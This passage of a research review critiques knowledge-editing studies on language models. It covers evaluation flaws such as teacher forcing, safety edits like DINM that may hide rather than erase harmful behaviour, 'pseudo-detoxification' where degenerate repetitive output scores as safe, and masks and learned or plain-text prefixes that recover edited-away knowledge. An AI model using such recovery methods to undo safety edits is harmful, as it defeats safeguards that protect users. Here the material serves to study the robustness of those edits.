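Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets, but the WCF figures contradict this. On WCF, MEMIT's edited answer appeared after "is not" only 6.2% of the time, and no editor exceeded 8.2% on Llama. A looser measure, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, gives 80.3% for MEMIT. So the model still tended to favour the new answer over the old one after "is not", but it usually wrote something else.

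The negation test also lacks a comparison with unedited models. An unedited Llama might well complete "is not" with "French". In that case, part of the 69.4% on MCF would reflect the model's ordinary trouble with negation rather than a fault in the edit.

The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers used "is not English" as the edit and then asked for the mother tongue, the model usually answered "English", which an unedited model would have had no reason to do. The result is less surprising given that these editors apply the change at the last word of the subject, here "Darrieux". The model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has not reached "is" or "is not", and the edit takes effect either way.

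The true-or-false test does include a check on the unedited model. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit, and statements that it had originally called neither true nor false. The results were poor, and they were worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After MEMIT edits, that model accepted only 37.3% of the new MCF statements, although it produced 93.4% of the new answers. General damage may explain some of this gap, since 2,000 edits were enough to ruin models in other experiments. But damage does not fully explain it, because the model could still produce most of the new answers. The gap is good evidence that many edits change a model's response without changing what it treats as true.

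### How testing inflated the success scores

Under realistic conditions, edited models seem to give even the new answer less often. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again in an ordinary question-answering test. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. Success also fell by roughly half on the existing ZsRE benchmark, so the new questions were not the main cause.

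One cause was *teacher forcing*. Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo". In normal use, the model would continue from "Pablo" and probably get the answer wrong. Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next token. The model can then get credit for "Coppola", which it might never have produced on its own.

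Older tests also cut the output to the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model goes on to say, and gave credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues changed these conditions separately on Llama-3-8B. The table arranges their results, for prompts that included instructions, from the most lenient test to the strictest. (FT-M fine-tunes one layer on the answer.)

| How the answer was produced and judged | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
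|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, cut to length, partial credit | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut to length, partial credit | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Free generation, cut to length, language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Free generation, natural stop, language model as judge | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

All four editors lost more points when answers were allowed to run on than when teacher forcing was removed, though the paper's abstract emphasizes teacher forcing. ROME lost 8 points when the model had to generate freely and 23 when it also had to end the answer itself. Some edited models repeated the right name over and over, or followed a correct answer with something false. This differs from failing to learn the fact, though either would serve a user badly.

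Yang and colleagues used EasyEdit to run every editor, including the Zhang group's own WISE. The toolkit now offers the paper's evaluation alongside its older one, so anyone comparing EasyEdit scores has to check which evaluation produced them.

### What Zhang's group had already found

Zhang's group raised the problem of related facts before most of these critics. In May 2023, Zhang and colleagues added portability to the usual tests and found that existing editors had limited portability. RippleEdits appeared two months later with a fuller set of criteria. KnowEdit then drew on both, and its results are no more favorable to editing than the critics'. On recent facts, ROME and MEMIT scored about 97 for edit success but only about 56 for portability.

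In *Unveiling the Pitfalls*, Li and colleagues went on to study two problems that tests of a single edit can't reveal.

They call the first *knowledge conflict*. Suppose one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a later edit changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should now say that Jacques is married to Maurice. To see whether the outdated marriage had faded, they compared its probability after the first edit, p₁, with its probability after the second, p₂:

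conflict magnitude = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

On GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the outdated fact's probability by 97% and MEND reduced it by 61%, while ROME and MEMIT left it almost unchanged. ROME and MEMIT attach an edit to its subject, so an edit about Jacques does not change a fact stored under Marie.

Two edits can also conflict because of a third fact. If one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French and a later one changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German, the model can infer that the first edit is out of date only if it retains the fact that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. In cases like this on GPT-J, ROME edits cut the probability of the linking fact by 81%, and fine-tuning cut it by 90%.

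*Knowledge distortion* is damage that remains after someone reverses an edit. Li and colleagues took facts with several right answers, such as the awards a person has won, changed one answer to something false and then changed it back. After ROME edits to GPT-J, 67% of the other right answers were less likely than before. The figure was 79% when the false answer was unrelated in meaning to the true ones. So a notebook that edits a model to name a different president and then reverses the edit may not restore the original model.

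Their remedy for distortion, Multi-Label Edit, trains the model on several right answers at once. With MEMIT, it reduced the two corresponding figures from 57% and 72% to 2% and 4%, but edit success fell from 99.7% to 80.3% in the harder condition, and the editor must know the other right answers in advance. For conflicts, they only suggested using logical rules to detect contradictory edits.

KnowEdit's analysis of causal tracing helps connect these failures. If tracing locates the entity rather than the whole fact, an edit there can easily disturb other facts about the same entity while failing to update related facts that the model retrieves another way. This would also explain why the words after the subject have so little effect.

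### CaKE and the path to an answer

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) developed this into an account of how models answer questions in several steps. Zhang and Gu wrote it with Nanyun Peng, a co-author of Gu's 2024 critique, and others.

Their example is "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". According to Yao and colleagues, the model handles it in three stages:

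1. Early layers work out the country, while processing the part of the question about Mathews's citizenship.
2. Middle layers carry the country, along with the request for a capital, to the last word of the question.
3. Later layers look up the capital of that country.

They tested this by replacing the country's representation at the last word with that of another country. Llama-3-8B then gave the substitute country's answer in 85% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B did in 97%. Replacing the request (for example, asking for a capital instead of a currency) worked only about 55% of the time, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

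On this account, an edit fails when it is in the wrong layers for the question. ROME and MEMIT edit early layers. If the edited fact belongs to the second step, the relevant entity may emerge only after those layers, so the edit is not used. WISE edits late layers. If the edited fact belongs to the first step, the model has already used the old fact by the time it reaches them. In further tests, ROME did worse when the edited fact came second and WISE did worse when it came first, which fits this explanation.

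CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) responds by training the model to use a new fact at different stages. To teach a model that someone is now a Japanese citizen, it combines three kinds of text:

- plain statements of the fact in several wordings;
- puzzles that identify the person indirectly, for example by saying that they wear green and asking for the citizenship of the person in green;
- puzzles that require a further step, for example by saying that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asking which page mentions the person's country.

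Another language model writes these exercises, and CaKE then trains on them with LoRA across every layer. In effect, this removes the need to find one place to edit. It also loses some of the efficiency that made editing attractive, since each fact now needs its own set of exercises.

Yao and colleagues tested CaKE on MQuAKE, whose questions take two to four steps to answer. The table shows accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first for the individual steps and then for whole questions.

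| Method | Single steps, false facts | Whole questions, false facts | Whole questions, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 62.9 |
| LoRA on the bare fact | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 |

The paper reports an average gain of 20% for CaKE, which seems to mean percentage points over the best rival. General abilities hardly changed. The unedited model correctly answered only 27% of the whole questions about false facts (presumably marked against the original, true answers), which means that much of the difficulty existed before any edit. CaKE therefore seems to teach some reasoning along with each fact. Its lead shrank to about 10 points on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where plain LoRA did much better than on the small Llama.

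CaKE still failed on more than 40% of the questions about false facts in the table, and Yao and colleagues did not test reversed facts, for example by asking which office Biden holds. They also tested only direct answers. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which turns a two-step question into two simpler ones and could make standard editors look better, though Yao and colleagues note that inconsistencies between steps remain. They did not try CaKE on refusals either. Its exercises depend on definite answers, such as a page number, and the equivalent for teaching a model which requests are harmful is not obvious.

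## Whether editing removes unsafe behaviour or hides it

CaKE has not been tested on refusals, so DINM is still the main evidence from Zhang's group that editing can make a model safer. Wang and colleagues claim that DINM does more than make a model refuse often. They say SFT and DPO teach a model to bypass the weights that produce harmful text, while DINM "attempts to erase" the toxicity in those weights. But if the edit only hides the behaviour, the right prompt might still bring it out.

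### The case for erasure

Wang and colleagues tested their account on Mistral-7B with a toxicity probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. They trained the probe on Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels. The trained probe amounts to a direction w in the model's internal space that stands for toxicity. They compared w with each column v of the matrix that DINM edits, using cosine similarity:

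cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

They treated a column as more toxic the more closely its direction matched w. They also used SafeEdit's 1,350 test prompts to measure how far each method shifted the activations entering the matrix.

SFT and DPO left the matrix about as toxic as before but shifted the activations a lot. DINM reduced the matrix's toxicity by 2.72% without shifting the activations at all.

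DINM causes no shift because it freezes everything that comes before the matrix, so the same prompt has to produce the same activations. SFT trains all of the model's weights, so its effects are spread out and may barely show in a single matrix. The comparison therefore partly reflects which weights each method could change. It also gives a reason to doubt that DINM erases unsafe behaviour. On Mistral, DINM edits the last of 32 layers, so the first 31 process a harmful prompt exactly as they did before and still contribute whatever they did to a harmful answer.

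A fall of 2.72% is also small for something called erasure. At face value, more than 97% of the measured toxicity remained, although an average over thousands of columns could hide a large change in a few of them. The probe is poorly matched to the task too. It was trained on abusive comments, so it might not classify a polite answer about where to sell stolen art (one of SafeEdit's questions) as toxic.

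Wang and colleagues call their explanation a "hypothetical mechanism" and write that DINM reduces toxicity only to a certain extent. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) less cautiously describes their analysis as demonstrating that DINM goes further than SFT and DPO because its changes are permanent. But permanence doesn't show that a behaviour has been removed, since a weight change that only blocks it is just as permanent.

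### How much the edit contributes

DINM combines an edit with an added system prompt, and Wang and colleagues also tested the two separately. The table averages defense success and the four defense generalization scores. (The first row is calculated from the paper's separate scores.)

| | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.10 | 43.70 |
| System prompt alone | 71.64 | 64.75 |
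| Edit alone | 80.33 | 81.74 |
| Both | 96.55 | 88.59 |

On Mistral, the full method gained about 50 points. The edit added 34 points by itself but only 25 when the system prompt was already in place, so it accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the gain. On LLaMA2, it accounts for between about half and 85%.

The edit did worst when both the question and the attack template were new, which is where erasure should have helped most. In that case, the system prompt alone beat the edit alone on both models, narrowly on LLaMA2 (55.33 against 52.17) and clearly on Mistral. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt that explicitly told the model to refuse unsafe requests. On LLaMA2, it raised the share of safe responses to the same question in a new template from 77.28% to 90.89%, but on Mistral it lowered general performance by 11.17%.

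Wang and colleagues also argue that finding the toxic layer matters a great deal. On Mistral, the average safety score fell from 96.55 to 67.88 when they edited a randomly chosen layer instead. That was layer 1, the worst of the three alternatives they tried, and it scored lower than the system prompt with no edit. Layers 15 and 31 scored 76.73 and 77.57. Layer 32, the last layer, was easily the best of the four, but the search picked it for every Mistral prompt, so a fixed rule of editing the last layer would have done as well. The search may favour late layers because hidden states tend to grow larger as they pass through a model, and the distances between them grow too.

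Even if layer 32 is the best place to edit, the harmful behaviour may not be stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether facts are best edited where they are stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used causal tracing to estimate where the model stored each one, and applied ROME at different layers. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. But some layers were easier to edit than others, whatever the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

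The same could be true of refusals, and layer 32 may just be a convenient place to impose them. Hase and colleagues did not test refusals, and DINM locates its layer by a different method, so their result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, but it does mean the layer comparison can't show that editing erased the unsafe behaviour.

### When nonsense counts as safe

A model can also score well on safety because the edit has broken it. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an edited model that answers a question about hacking a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier classifies this answer as safe because it contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this *pseudo-detoxification*.

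They tested DINM on six models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each response as safe or unsafe, and a separate program checked for extreme repetition, such as one word dominating the text, the same phrases covering most of it, or a loop at the end. In the first experiment, they made edits for 50 SafeEdit prompts. In another, they applied ten edits in a row to the same model and tested it on all ten prompts after each edit. They counted a response as a failure if it was unsafe or extremely repetitive.

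| Model | Separate edits, high learning rate | Up to ten cumulative edits, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Noticeable repetition | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama3-8B | Almost entirely repetitive | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | Almost entirely repetitive | Severe repetition |
| Ministral-8B | Almost entirely repetitive | Little repetition, but more unsafe responses |
| Qwen2-7B | No noticeable repetition | Worse after more than eight edits |
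| Qwen3-8B | Noticeable repetition | Severe repetition |

The first column of results is unfair to DINM on Mistral. Dong and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for every model. Wang and colleagues had used that rate for LLaMA2 but a rate 50 times smaller for Mistral.

Dong and colleagues also varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and the number of steps from 1 to 15. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe responses but more repetition, similar to the trade-off between control and utility that Zhang's group later described for steering. On Mistral, with small learning rates, unsafe responses fell only partway before levelling off. That is hard to reconcile with the 95% defense success that Wang and colleagues report at the smallest of these rates, though the two teams used different safety classifiers. *DSCD*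 (2025), which proposes another detoxification method, also reports lower averages for DINM, 61.33% and 74.28% in two sets of results. Differences in models or settings may explain some of the gap.

The cumulative test is fairer because Dong and colleagues first chose the settings that gave each model the fewest failures, but it used only ten prompts in one random order. One such failure is enough to show that DINM is unreliable over repeated edits, though it gives little idea of how often the problem would occur.

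Wang and colleagues had already admitted the repetition and the need to test sequential edits. One of their examples of a safe response from Mistral states three times in a row that selling stolen art is against the law. It is a poor answer but still a refusal, and a repetition detector may not distinguish it from "Car. Car. Car." Dong and colleagues added evidence that repetition can inflate the safety score.

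They also tested DINM in nine languages. They combined 60 prompts from SafeEdit with 40 from another benchmark and translated them into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Only Qwen2-7B improved consistently when they edited and tested in the same language. The other models did much worse, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made Ministral less safe. Edits in English mostly failed to protect models in other languages, except in Qwen2-7B.

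The results on Qwen2-7B are the best evidence in DINM's favour. Human annotators judged 88 of its 100 English responses unsafe before editing and 3 afterwards. Edits in English also reduced the number of unsafe Chinese responses from 90 in 100 to 2, so the effect can't have depended only on English phrases. However, Dong and colleagues did not check how the model answered harmless requests. Lu and colleagues found that DINM could drastically change other models' answers to such requests, so Qwen2-7B may have become safer partly by refusing too much.

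### Old facts that survive an edit

Researchers have tested whether edits merely hide old facts much more thoroughly than whether they hide harmful behaviour. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe *superficial editing*. For example, a model edited to replace Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president correctly names Trump, but may go back to Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Xie and colleagues also tried prompts that repeated the old answer or included a summary of its Wikipedia article. With the summaries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit edits and 70% after PMET edits, although both methods scored about 95% or more on the ordinary test.

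These percentages exaggerate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases in which models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted to the old answer. Their prompts also contain that answer, so a model could copy it even if it no longer stored it. They traced the reversions partly to a few attention heads in later layers, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Switching these heads off after ROME edits cut the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%. They take this as evidence that the heads hold the original knowledge, but switching off heads that copy from the prompt might have a similar effect.

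Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, because their method never gives the model the old answer to a test question. They used EasyEdit to make thousands of false edits to three models with ROME and MEMIT. For each combination of model and editor, they trained one mask, which sets certain weights in an edited matrix to zero. Each mask had to work for many different edits (3,000 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT), so it could not simply store the answers. They then tested the masks on new edits (1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT). The model ranked the original answer above the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases with a mask, compared with at most 7.2% without one. The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer.

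Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. They suggest that an edit adds an unusually strong signal, which draws later attention layers away from the original fact. When they kept a mask that removes certain weights in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on those weights. Suppression would also help explain why edits fail to spread to related facts, since much of the model would still be using the old fact.

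A mask reverses every edit it can, including useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* how to undo selected edits while largely preserving the others, without access to the original model. Like Holmov and colleagues, they had to change the weights.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered facts that editing had overwritten, without changing the model's weights. Their method, MEMENTO, learns a prefix of 16 vectors to place before a question. They trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A fact counted as recovered if the edited model's top prediction matched its prediction before editing. The prefixes recovered 80.07% of the held-out facts on average and usually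 still worked on models edited with a different method.

Feeding vectors into a model requires more access than most users have, so Baser and colleagues also searched for prefixes made of ordinary text. These recovered 49.0% of the facts. Once someone has found such a prefix, anyone who can type a prompt could use it.

However, MEMENTO also raised the average share of correct answers on unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so some of its success on edited models may come from improving recall in general. It weakened the measured effect of MEMIT's edits by 64% to 87%, but the reduction was similar for facts it failed to recover. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the original knowledge is intact in any particular part of the model. Still, the prefix could not have contained the answers to 1,000 facts outside its training set, so those answers had to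 come from the edited model.

### From facts to harmful behaviour

Recovering a fact is different from recovering a harmful behaviour, because a fact has one short original answer that researchers can check, while a safety edit covers countless possible requests and answers. Holmov and colleagues' explanation also can't apply to DINM on Mistral, because it depends on attention layers after the edited one, and DINM edits layer 32, which is Mistral's last. The experiments on facts make it plausible, but do not demonstrate, that DINM hides harmful behaviour.

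No published study appears to have tried to restore unsafe behaviour in a DINM-edited model with a learned mask or prefix. SafeEdit's unfamiliar templates are a weaker test, because nobody designed them to defeat the edit. A proper recovery test would also need to apply the same prefix to the unedited model. If the prefix made both models equally unsafe, it would be an ordinary attack, and its success would be little evidence of what unsafe behaviour the edit had left in the model.

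Zhang's group has faced a similar measurement problem in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular training data. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with Zhang as last and corresponding author, describes the team's entry in a competition to remove creative texts, personal details and other documents from a model. The entry came second of 26 teams. One measure was a membership inference attack, which uses a model's predictions to infer whether a text was in its training data. The ideal score is 0.5, no better than guessing, and the model scored 0.501 in the team's local tests.

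The same model answered "6 6 6 6" both when asked about someone's email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its accuracy on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 88% to 35%. Xu and colleagues concluded that membership inference and ROUGE, which measures word overlap, are insufficient to judge whether unlearning has worked. ROUGE can miss a leaked email address if the surrounding text is worded differently. They reached this conclusion almost a year before Dong and colleagues described pseudo-detoxification in models edited with DINM.

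Xu and colleagues blame unlearning's lack of a clear goal, and they argue against adding requirements such as resistance to relearning, in which someone trains the deleted material back into the model. That may be reasonable for deleting personal data on request, but it is harder to accept for a safety edit, which has to withstand deliberate attempts to undo it.
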